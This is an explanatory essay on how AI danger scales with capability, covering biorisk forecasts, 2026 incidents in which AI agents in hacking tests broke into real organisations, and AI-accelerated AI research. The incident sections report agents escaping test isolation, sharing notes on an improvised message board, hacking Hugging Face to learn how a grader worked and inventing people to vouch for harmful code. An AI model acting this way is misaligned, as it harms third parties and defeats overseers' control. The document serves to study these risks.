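Human-caused epidemics are too rare for anyone to measure their yearly risk by counting them, so the alternative is to ask people who know the field. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people.

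The median expert put the risk of such an epidemic at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models reached several stated levels of capability, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If the risk stayed constant for 20 years, the chance of at least one epidemic would be 6% at the lower rate and 26% at the higher one.

These figures give only two points on a risk curve, so they show how far the risk might rise but not whether it would rise gradually or suddenly.

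The study also covered how safeguards would change the risk. By simple arithmetic, a developer that blocks all harmful help from AI removes at most the 1.2 percentage points that AI has added. Measures that hinder every attacker, such as checks by companies that sell biological materials, can also reduce the original 0.3%.

A later survey estimates part of the curve. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the results of the Hong trial. They then asked how the risk of a large human-caused outbreak would change depending on the results of a repeat trial with newer models. They counted an outbreak as large if it killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage.

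| Novices who complete the core tasks with AI | Median estimate of outbreak risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

This curve is nearly a straight line. Each increase of ten percentage points in novice success adds about 0.2 percentage points of risk, with no sign of a sudden jump at any level. After learning that the trial had found no clear uplift, the respondents lowered their median estimate of the risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected a repeat of the trial to find a success rate of 7% in 2026 and only 11% in 2030, an increase that would hardly raise the risk on their curve.

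The exact numbers are doubtful. The median respondent had predicted that 27% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, five times the true share, and the virologists predicted less accurately than the generalist forecasters. Before the trial's results came out, the middle half of the risk estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. The estimates were much closer together in the second survey, but by then the respondents had seen one another's forecasts, so some of the agreement may be conformity.

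Parry and colleagues plotted risk against the share of novices who succeed, not against the capability of the AI. If a small improvement in AI raised that share from 5% to 50%, their straight line would become a steep rise when plotted against AI capability. The survey is evidence of how the risk of epidemics depends on the share of novices who succeed, but it provides little evidence of how that share depends on AI capability.

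### One attacker and many

For a single attacker, the second step can be sharp. Suppose someone can complete every stage of an attack except one. Their danger threshold is the point where AI covers everything they lack for that stage, because covering only half of it would still leave the attack impossible.

A trained biologist may need very little help to make a biological weapon, while most novices would need a great deal, so different people become capable at different times as AI improves. The total number of capable people then rises smoothly, even if each person becomes capable suddenly. A company threshold such as Anthropic's CB-1 or CB-2 level for chemical and biological weapons therefore depends on which kind of person the company has in mind.

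*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses this idea to estimate risk from a test result. Suppose AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also clearly improves attack planning in a separate study. The report estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. It equates this with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, but stresses that the uncertainty is high.

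The smoothing works well when harm adds up, as it does with burglaries, where twice as many capable burglars do about twice as much damage. It works less well if one success is a catastrophe. What matters then is the chance that at least one attacker succeeds. If N attackers try independently and a share q of them have enough skill, that chance is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

As an invented example, suppose an attack succeeds if the attacker has at least 100 points of skill. Without AI, attackers' skill follows a bell curve with an average of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10. AI help adds the same number of points to every attacker's skill.

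| Number of attackers | AI help at which the chance of a success is 10% | AI help at which it is 90% | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, of unknown skill | 37 points | 63 points | 26 points |
| 10 | 27 points | 42 points | 15 points |
| 1,000 | 13 points | 22 points | 9 points |

With more attackers, the danger begins at a lower level of AI capability and rises more steeply, because the outcome depends on the most skilled attacker. Among a thousand people, the top skill level is high and fairly predictable. When the chance of a catastrophe reaches 90% in this example, only about one attacker in 430 can succeed, so a trial that measured the average novice would find almost no effect.

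So differences in skill make the risk grow gradually only under certain conditions. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is small, as it is in all the forecasts above, the formula is close to N × q, and the risk grows in proportion to the number of capable attackers. It may be safe to expect a nearly straight line in that range if the number of capable attackers grows slowly. If many people tried, or if AI quickly made many of them capable, the curve would steepen well before the typical novice could succeed.

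The example is more pessimistic than reality in some respects. Few people want to cause an epidemic, and those who do may not be the most skilled. Some releases would fail, and some outbreaks would die out. In the example, everyone also gets the same amount of help, whereas *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and notice wrong answers.

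AI help can add more risk when it goes to a trained person than to a novice, even if it multiplies the novice's chance of success by more. Suppose it raises a novice's chance of success at each of five independent stages from 30% to 42%, and a trained person's from 80% to 95%. The novice's chance of completing all five rises 5.4 times, but only from 0.24% to 1.3%. The trained person's rises 2.4 times, from 33% to 77%. That increase is about forty times as large in percentage points as the novice's.

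Righetti thinks researchers should start designing trials with expert participants now. These are harder to run than trials with beginners, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define. Researchers would learn more about the most capable attackers from such trials than from another trial with beginners, though beginners are far more numerous.

A rare catastrophe also leaves little time to learn from experience. If the 10,000 expected deaths in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* correspond to the rise of half a percentage point in yearly risk, the average epidemic would kill about two million people. In 199 years out of 200, the added risk would cause no epidemic. A company under cyberattack can learn from moderate losses before a complete takeover, but deaths from man-made epidemics might stay at zero until the first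 disaster. Earlier warning would have to come from failed attempts and laboratory trials that record how far people get.

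## Agents that reached real systems in 2026

So far the danger has come from people who use AI to do harm. But in July 2026 the public learned that AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, had attacked real organisations while taking hacking tests, although nobody had asked them to. Without a human attacker, the risk depends on how skilled the agents are, whether they can reach real systems, how many run at once, and how often they attempt harmful acts unasked (their inclination). A developer can change each of these separately, so the question is which of them had changed when the danger appeared.

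### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident hit Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the attack to 8 May, when an agent in a training run needed files from the internet but its test environment blocked access. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal service that supplied agents with software. Within days, other agents were using the service to leave one another notes, and by 26 May some had reached the internet through it.

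On 26 June, agents in a hacking test took control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. The agents' traffic knocked the service out on 4 July. OpenAI then rebuilt it, closed the gaps it had found and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

A day later agents were online again by a different route. On 10 July one of them found exposed login details for Hugging Face accounts on the internet, and from 11 to 13 July agents broke into parts of the company's live systems. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one machine to administrator-level control over several groups of machines. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face knew that an AI agent system had attacked it but not which model the system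 used. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the attack to its own tests.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best outside account. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board that other agents had improvised and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

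METR's account has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The two organisations agreed on the questions, but OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential details from the report. The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, for much of the analysis.

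The attack resulted from a mistaken assumption about grading. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. Within hours the agents had found a way to work out the codes without solving the tasks, but they assumed that an automated grader would check how they had obtained them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the codes and passed.

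### What changed in July

A sudden gain in skill can't explain the timing. Testing a model doesn't train it, so the models were no more skilled on 11 July than on 8 July. METR found that about 20% of the agents on the message board were working on Hugging Face when one of them confirmed a way to read the company's files. The share then quickly rose to more than 90%.

Over a longer period, skill may well have changed. In July OpenAI described the research model as "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in its August report it called the two "comparable in scale". Both descriptions can be true, because models of the same size can differ in skill. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. The research model made up 95% of the attackers, but we can't tell from this whether it was more inclined to attack without knowing how many agents of each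 kind OpenAI had launched.

The number of agents mattered in two ways. More agents can try more things, just as more attackers do in the biological example. And when agents share what they find, only one of them has to overcome each obstacle. Suppose an attack has five steps and each agent has a 1% chance of managing any one of them. An agent working alone completes all five about once in ten billion attempts. If n agents share every discovery, the group gets past a step as soon as one member does, so its chance of completing the attack is

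P = (1 − 0.99ⁿ)⁵

| Number of agents | Chance that one succeeds if all work alone | Chance that the group succeeds if they share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 125,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | 10% |
| 300 | 1 in 33 million | 78% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 99.98% |

The agents are equally skilled in every row. The example exaggerates the benefit of sharing, because copies of the same model tend to fail at the same steps. But the real attack followed a similar pattern. One agent found the login details and later the way to read files, another gained control of a machine, and hundreds of others built on these discoveries.

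METR thinks a single agent of similar skill probably could not have reached some of the group's milestones, even if it ran for a long time. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to run experiments for the others. METR says it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. By 13 July, the agents still had no general way to fool the grader.

Agents could also use what earlier agents had discovered. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of OpenAI's internal service. They did not need to repeat the work that had first gained that control.

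### Why the agents took part

How often the agents misbehaved depended heavily on their tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part.

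Training had strengthened the habit. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes been rewarded for completing training tasks by forbidden routes. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the rate of such probing rose as training went on. In their recorded reasoning, the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. According to METR, they joined it because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating, and because they generally tended to help other agents.

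After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model working on ExploitGym tries to compromise computer systems that are off limits. When OpenAI added the software and standing instructions from its products, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 in some experiments. This is the clearest evidence that a model's inclination can change while its skill stays the same, because only the set-up around the model was different. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that its models behave more safely in its products than in its tests.

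### When the connection was already open

The news from OpenAI prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes Anthropic as saying that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had reached real organisations, four of them the same one. The earliest incident, in April, had gone unnoticed for about three months.

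Tarre (2026) explains in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* that the models in these cases were told they were in a simulation without internet access. The connection was actually live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which helped run the tests. The models therefore did not have to break out of anything, and they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. The breaches required skill and an open connection, but little or no inclination to disobey.

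Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic's total includes every run in which Claude could have got online, so this rate doesn't measure how often a model attacks real systems once it has a connection.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise that AISI ran in July with seven models, all with internet access. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous activity. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

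Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs. These percentages are less reliable than they look because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused what earlier ones had left online.

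In a number of runs, the task also encouraged bad behaviour because mistaken instructions led the agent to conclude that it could only succeed by going beyond the exercise. But some agents went beyond the exercise even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI is not sure when the agents recognised that they were dealing with real people.

Willison called the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given that AISI had provided internet access and switched off the filters. That is a fair criticism of the set-up, but it doesn't explain why five of the seven models stayed within bounds under the same conditions.

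### Skill and inclination in GPT-6 Astra

AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the model attempted supply-chain attacks against simulated maintainers of open-source projects. These attacks plant harmful code in software that other people use.

OpenAI's own results are more reassuring. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model's safety tests, calls Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 coding and office tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra (about once per 1,600 tasks) and 73 times for Sol (about once per 740).

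Fewer flags in office work don't rule out more completed attacks in a hacking test. To complete an attack, a model has to attempt one and also succeed at it:

share of runs with a completed attack = share with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

Irregular found that Astra did much better than Sol on easy, medium and hard hacking challenges, although neither model solved any in the hardest category. Astra could therefore complete more attacks than Sol even if it attempted no more.

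But a difference in skill can plausibly explain only a limited gap in completed attacks. In an invented example, suppose that Astra completed an attack in 30% of the runs of a hacking test and Sol in 6%, and that Astra was half as likely as Sol to attempt one, in line with OpenAI's result. Astra must have attempted an attack in at least 30% of runs, so Sol must have attempted one in at least 60%, and at least 90% of Sol's attempts must have failed. That is possible, but a gap this wide would suggest that Astra's better behaviour at office work did not fully carry over to hacking tasks. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to count attempts separately from completed attacks.

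Socket, a security software company, accepts that Astra behaved better in the settings OpenAI tested, but points out that this doesn't show it will respect limits everywhere. Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall, but it searched for login details more often. OpenAI also warns that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

### Did capability have to come first?

Open connections and disabled filters had been common in hacking tests before 2026, apparently without incidents of this kind. This supports the objection that rising capability created the danger and that access was a minor detail. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved, which gives the objection some further support. The 44 uneventful runs with other models also support it, if those models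 were less capable.

The objection is correct that a model with no skill is harmless whatever it can reach, but this doesn't mean access matters less than skill, as a hypothetical example shows. A developer runs 100,000 tests, and an agent attempts an attack in 5% of the runs where it has an open connection. The weaker of two models succeeds in 0.1% of its attempts and the stronger one in 20%. The table gives the expected number of successful attacks.

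| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Connection open by mistake in 1 run in 1,000 | 0.005 | 1 |
| Connection open in every run | 5 | 1,000 |

The stronger model is 200 times as dangerous as the weaker one in both rows. While connections are almost always closed, this large gain in skill adds only about one successful attack. If the developer then opens every connection, the stronger model carries out 999 more successful attacks with no change in skill. The capability had to exist first, but access determined when the danger appeared.

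Anthropic's case fits this description. Its models already had the skill to break into real organisations in April, and the live connection turned that skill into breaches. The models' test scores alone showed nothing unusual that month.

OpenAI's case fits less well, because the agents opened the connection themselves. Suppose the stronger model in the example can also get past the barrier in 1% of the runs where the connection is closed. Then the expected number of successful attacks in the first row rises from 1 to 11. Going from the weaker model to the stronger one now multiplies the risk by about 2,200 instead of 200, because skill raises both the chance of getting access and the chance of using it successfully. A closed connection limits the risk only while the model can't open it, and a barrier that held for one model may not hold for the next.

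For the same reason, multiplying skill, access and inclination as if they were separate quantities can be misleading. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that danger depends on autonomy, access, persistence and weak safeguards as well as capability. They also warn against multiplying such factors in one universal formula, since their importance depends on how the harm comes about. In the Hugging Face attack, persistence helped the agents find a way out, and the message board then made hundreds of them more likely to join in.

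A model's skill and inclination are also harder to change quickly than its access. Retraining a model takes time, whereas AISI ended all its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the first alert. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and it is building monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test.

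## AI that speeds up AI research

AI agents also do ordinary work for the companies that build them. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Some of that work goes into the next models. Better AI can therefore speed up the research that produces better AI, so capability can grow faster even if the company hires nobody and buys no new chips.

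People often call AI that speeds up AI research "recursive self-improvement", but they mean different things by it. In a note for METR (2026), the economists Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill point out that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to its own improvement. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself without human help. Some feedback already existed, since engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but how strong it is remains an open question.

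### A simple model of the loop

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats the return on reinvested intelligence as the key issue. This return is how much more capable AI becomes when researchers apply a gain in its ability to further AI research.

Suppose an improvement adds one point to some capability score. It speeds up research enough to bring r more points, those bring r × r more, and so on. After n rounds the total gain is

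S = 1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If r is below 1, each round adds less than the one before, and the total never exceeds 1 / (1 − r). If r is 1, every round adds one point, and the total after n rounds is n. If r is above 1, each round adds more than the one before.

| r | Total after 20 rounds | Total after 200 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 18 | 87 | 100 |
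| 1 | 20 | 200 | no limit |
| 1.01 | 22 | 632 | no limit |
| 1.5 | about 6,600 | more than 10³⁵ | no limit |

Whether r is below or above 1 determines whether growth eventually stops, but the difference is hard to see at first. After 20 rounds, a process with r at 0.99, which will level off at 100 points, has reached 18, and one with r at 1.01, which will never stop growing, has reached 22. Real capability scores are too noisy to separate these two reliably. If a danger threshold lies at 110 points, however, AI never reaches it in the first case and passes it in round 75 in the second.

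Growth without limit can still be slow. A blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, compares such growth to a savings account that pays 1% interest. The balance grows exponentially, but the owner never experiences a "wealth explosion". The length of a round matters just as much as r. 75 rounds take 37.5 years if each lasts six months, but less than a year and a half if each lasts a week. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore treats the delay before an improvement speeds up research as separate from the strength of the feedback and the growing difficulty of further progress.

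### The comparison with a nuclear chain reaction

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares thresholds in AI to a nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to less than one new neutron on average, and grows exponentially if it leads to more than one. Adding a little uranium raises this average smoothly from just below one to just above it, although each collision works as before.

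The mathematics is the same as in the table, and the comparison correctly illustrates that smooth growth alone can't show that a threshold is far off. Some people find it reassuring that METR's time horizon has grown along a smooth exponential curve, but the neutron average also changes smoothly right up to the point where the reaction runs away.

The comparison is much weaker on timing. A generation of neutrons usually lasts a tiny fraction of a second, so a reaction can go through a thousand generations very quickly. If each generation is 1.01 times as large as the last, that multiplies the neutrons about 21,000 times. A round of AI research, from an idea to a trained model that researchers use, probably takes weeks or months. If r is only slightly above 1, people have far more time to notice what is happening.

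Physicists can also calculate how much uranium will start a runaway reaction, but nobody can calculate the equivalent threshold for AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that we don't know how far away it is. Even a good measurement of r might soon be out of date, because r rises as better models become more useful to researchers and falls as easy ideas run out. So r could rise above 1 for a year and then fall back, causing a burst of fast progress that ends by itself.

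### Estimates of the loop's strength

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to estimate how close the loop is to the threshold. They ask when AI would produce what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stop growing. Fully automating research would not guarantee this, because progress could still slow down if good ideas became harder to find faster than AI became better at finding them.

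They divide the loop into three links and multiply their strengths:

1. **From research to algorithms.** Research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so the economists assume that 1% more effort eventually brings about 1% more efficiency.
2. **From algorithms to capability.** Past models suggest that making algorithms about 15% more efficient adds one point to the Epoch index.
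3. **From capability to research.** A more capable model makes researchers more productive, but the economists have "almost no evidence" of how much.

The first two links give the condition for the third. If one extra index point makes research at least 15% more productive, it leads to at least one further point, and r is at least 1.

To estimate the third link roughly, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers had recently said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

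In the simple model's terms, r is then about 0.6, because one index point makes research 9% more productive, which eventually yields about 0.6 of another point. The economists conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. Their full model differs slightly from the table above. With r below 1 and no new outside inputs, progress in the full model keeps slowing down but has no fixed ceiling.

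The estimate could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely exaggerated, which would put r below 0.6. But 9% is an average since early 2025, and the latest index points are probably worth more to researchers than the first ones were. In their note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

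Ramez Naam thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to cause an explosion in capability, while the economists' figures imply it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger. If both measured the loop in the same way, Naam's claim would put r between 0.1 and 0.2. Such a wide disagreement isn't surprising, because the link from better AI to faster research is so poorly measured.

### How much research AI already does

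Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates the company's AI research tasks from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL4, AI "leads," meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, and none of it reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records.

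OpenAI's researchers have increased their use of AI just as quickly. A company chart that Willison describes shows daily AI spending for the median researcher rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. The share of OpenAI's research computing that goes to AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months, according to a company statement that Cunningham and colleagues quote.

These figures measure how much the companies use AI, not how much faster their research goes. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress in September, although Claude by then led a quarter of the work. The tasks AI leads may not be the ones that were holding up the next model. AI can also lead a task without saving the supervising researcher much time.

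Cunningham and colleagues cite better evidence about the quality of the work, from a comparison of research decisions by Claude and by people. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Sceptics expect judgement about what to try next to be among the last abilities AI gains.

### A doubled pace without a runaway loop

METR's November 2026 assessment, which is newer than most of this evidence, found a larger effect. It found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had put the increase at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Zvi. Anthropic gave 1.7 times for a later model, Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, according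 to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The result depends a good deal on the method. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that other analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their ability, which would make part of Anthropic's apparent acceleration an artefact, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

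METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes played a larger role in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the recent change at Anthropic. Progress can also speed up without a feedback loop. An earlier acceleration appeared on three of four capability measures, and Epoch AI traced it to reasoning models.

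Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, defended the redactions by saying the details would help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up the work.

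If the doubling is real, has the loop passed the threshold? Not necessarily, because the company keeps adding researchers and chips from outside. Suppose these alone would add one index point a month, and each point, whatever its source, later brings r more. The monthly gain g then settles where g = 1 + r × g, which gives

g = 1 / (1 − r)

An r of only 0.5 is enough to double the pace. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times corresponds to an r between 0.23 and 0.67. That whole range is below the threshold and consistent with the rough figure of 0.6 from Cunningham and colleagues, but the agreement is weak support because both numbers rely heavily on Anthropic's own data. The calculation also attributes the whole speed-up to the loop, which makes r look too high. But it leaves out any help from AI before October 2025 and any gains that have not yet had time to feed back, which makes r look too low.

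By the same formula, if r rose from 0.5 to 0.9, progress would go from twice its original pace to ten times, with the loop still below the threshold. A company that waited for proof of a self-sustaining loop could therefore miss a very large acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* similarly argues that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI research is fully automated.

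### What could hold the loop back

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as normal. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers. Even if the answers were accurate, employees writing code 12 times as fast would not make the whole company 12 times as fast.

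Engineers know the reason as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster, the whole project goes only about twice as fast, which would reconcile the polls with METR's estimate. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the slowest step at Anthropic.

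Amdahl's law allows for a late surge in the pace of research, though it is often cited as a reason to expect slow change. Suppose AI does its share of the work almost instantly. If that share is 50%, research goes about twice as fast. At 90% it goes about ten times as fast, and at 99% about a hundred times. Automating tasks at a steady rate would therefore raise the pace slowly for a long time, then steeply as the last few slow tasks were automated.

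Some of those tasks may be hard to remove. AI can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment may still occupy thousands of chips for days. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and other work outside its final training runs. They also discuss evidence that the most important algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large training runs. If so, an AI that was brilliant at research but had a fixed supply of chips would eventually run out of ways to use its ideas.

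Good ideas may also run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples and takes the low-hanging ones first. METR examined a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that the contestants' 82 improvements made training 33 times faster, or about 4% per improvement, and that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work. Six AI models then worked on a version that people had already refined 78 times, but improved it little despite a budget of up to $10,000.

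Some parts of the process have a fixed limit too. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, AI can at most double the program's speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with problems like this, where a computer can check the answer, and less with inventing new kinds of model. This could produce a spurt of progress that stalls once the checkable problems are solved. However, METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that conclusion, having changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

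### From faster progress to greater danger

The loop makes capability grow faster, but it doesn't determine how much harm a given level of capability does. In the made-up cyberattack example, where the AI's score rises by one point a month, the steepest part of the rise in expected loss takes six months. If AI research runs twice as fast, that part takes three months.

That could matter a great deal if defences improve at a fixed speed. Suppose the AI's score starts at 90, and defenders make attacks harder by one point a month, just enough to keep up with the AI. The expected loss then stays at about $45,000 a year. If the AI starts to gain two points a month and the defenders don't speed up, its score matches the difficulty of the attacks in ten months. Half of all attacks then succeed, and the expected loss reaches $500 million a year. If the defenders use the same AI to work twice as fast,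 the expected loss doesn't change, because the danger in this example comes from the difference between the two speeds.

Some safeguards will be hard to speed up. An automated monitor checks every action by the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's platform. In August it blocked more than 20,000 decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work a week for further review and sends about 50 of the most serious cases to people. Finding and training twice as many people who can judge those cases would be harder than buying the computing power to run twice as many agents.

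AI that built its successor without human help would add another danger, because a flaw in its values or behaviour could pass unnoticed into the next model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that full self-improvement might make people more likely to lose control of AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares think self-improvement could well happen very quickly, but their argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone requires only that AI keeps getting better, at any speed and whether or not it builds its own successors.

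The danger also depends on which capabilities the loop speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. The loop relies on the narrow ones, so it could accelerate while progress elsewhere stayed slow. The researchers expect the fastest gains in software, mathematics and games, where AI can test its answers on a computer. Hacking has much in common with these fields, so a strong loop might soon make cyberattacks more dangerous. It would do much less to speed up the slow laboratory work behind a biological weapon.

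## Large jumps in capability without a matching jump in danger

Computers can also check the answers to puzzle games. Between March and September 2026, the best official score on one set of them, ARC-AGI-3, rose from 0.5% to 62.7%, while broad measures of AI capability climbed at their usual pace. An AI model harms no one by solving a puzzle. The atomic bomb was a much bigger leap. It killed more than 100,000 people within a month of its first test, but the means to destroy whole countries took years longer to build.

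### What the puzzles test

Each puzzle is a turn-based game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by trial what the moves do, what counts as winning and how to win, over several levels that build on one another. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would not help.

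Ten people tried each game, and the designers considered only games that at least two of them finished. This is what the foundation means when it writes that humans can solve 100% of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored only 48% on the public games.

The score for a level depends on the number of moves. If a good human player needs h moves and the AI needs a, the AI's score is

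(h / a)²

up to a cap slightly above 100%. A model that needs twice as many moves as the human gets 25%, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%, after which the run ends. Later levels count for more than early ones.

Squaring probably explains little of the rise in 2026, although it can make steady improvement look abrupt. A model that goes from using five times as many moves as a human to twice as many gains 21 points, and it gains another 75 by matching the human. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. The score therefore depends mostly on how many levels the model works out at all.

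### How large was the jump?

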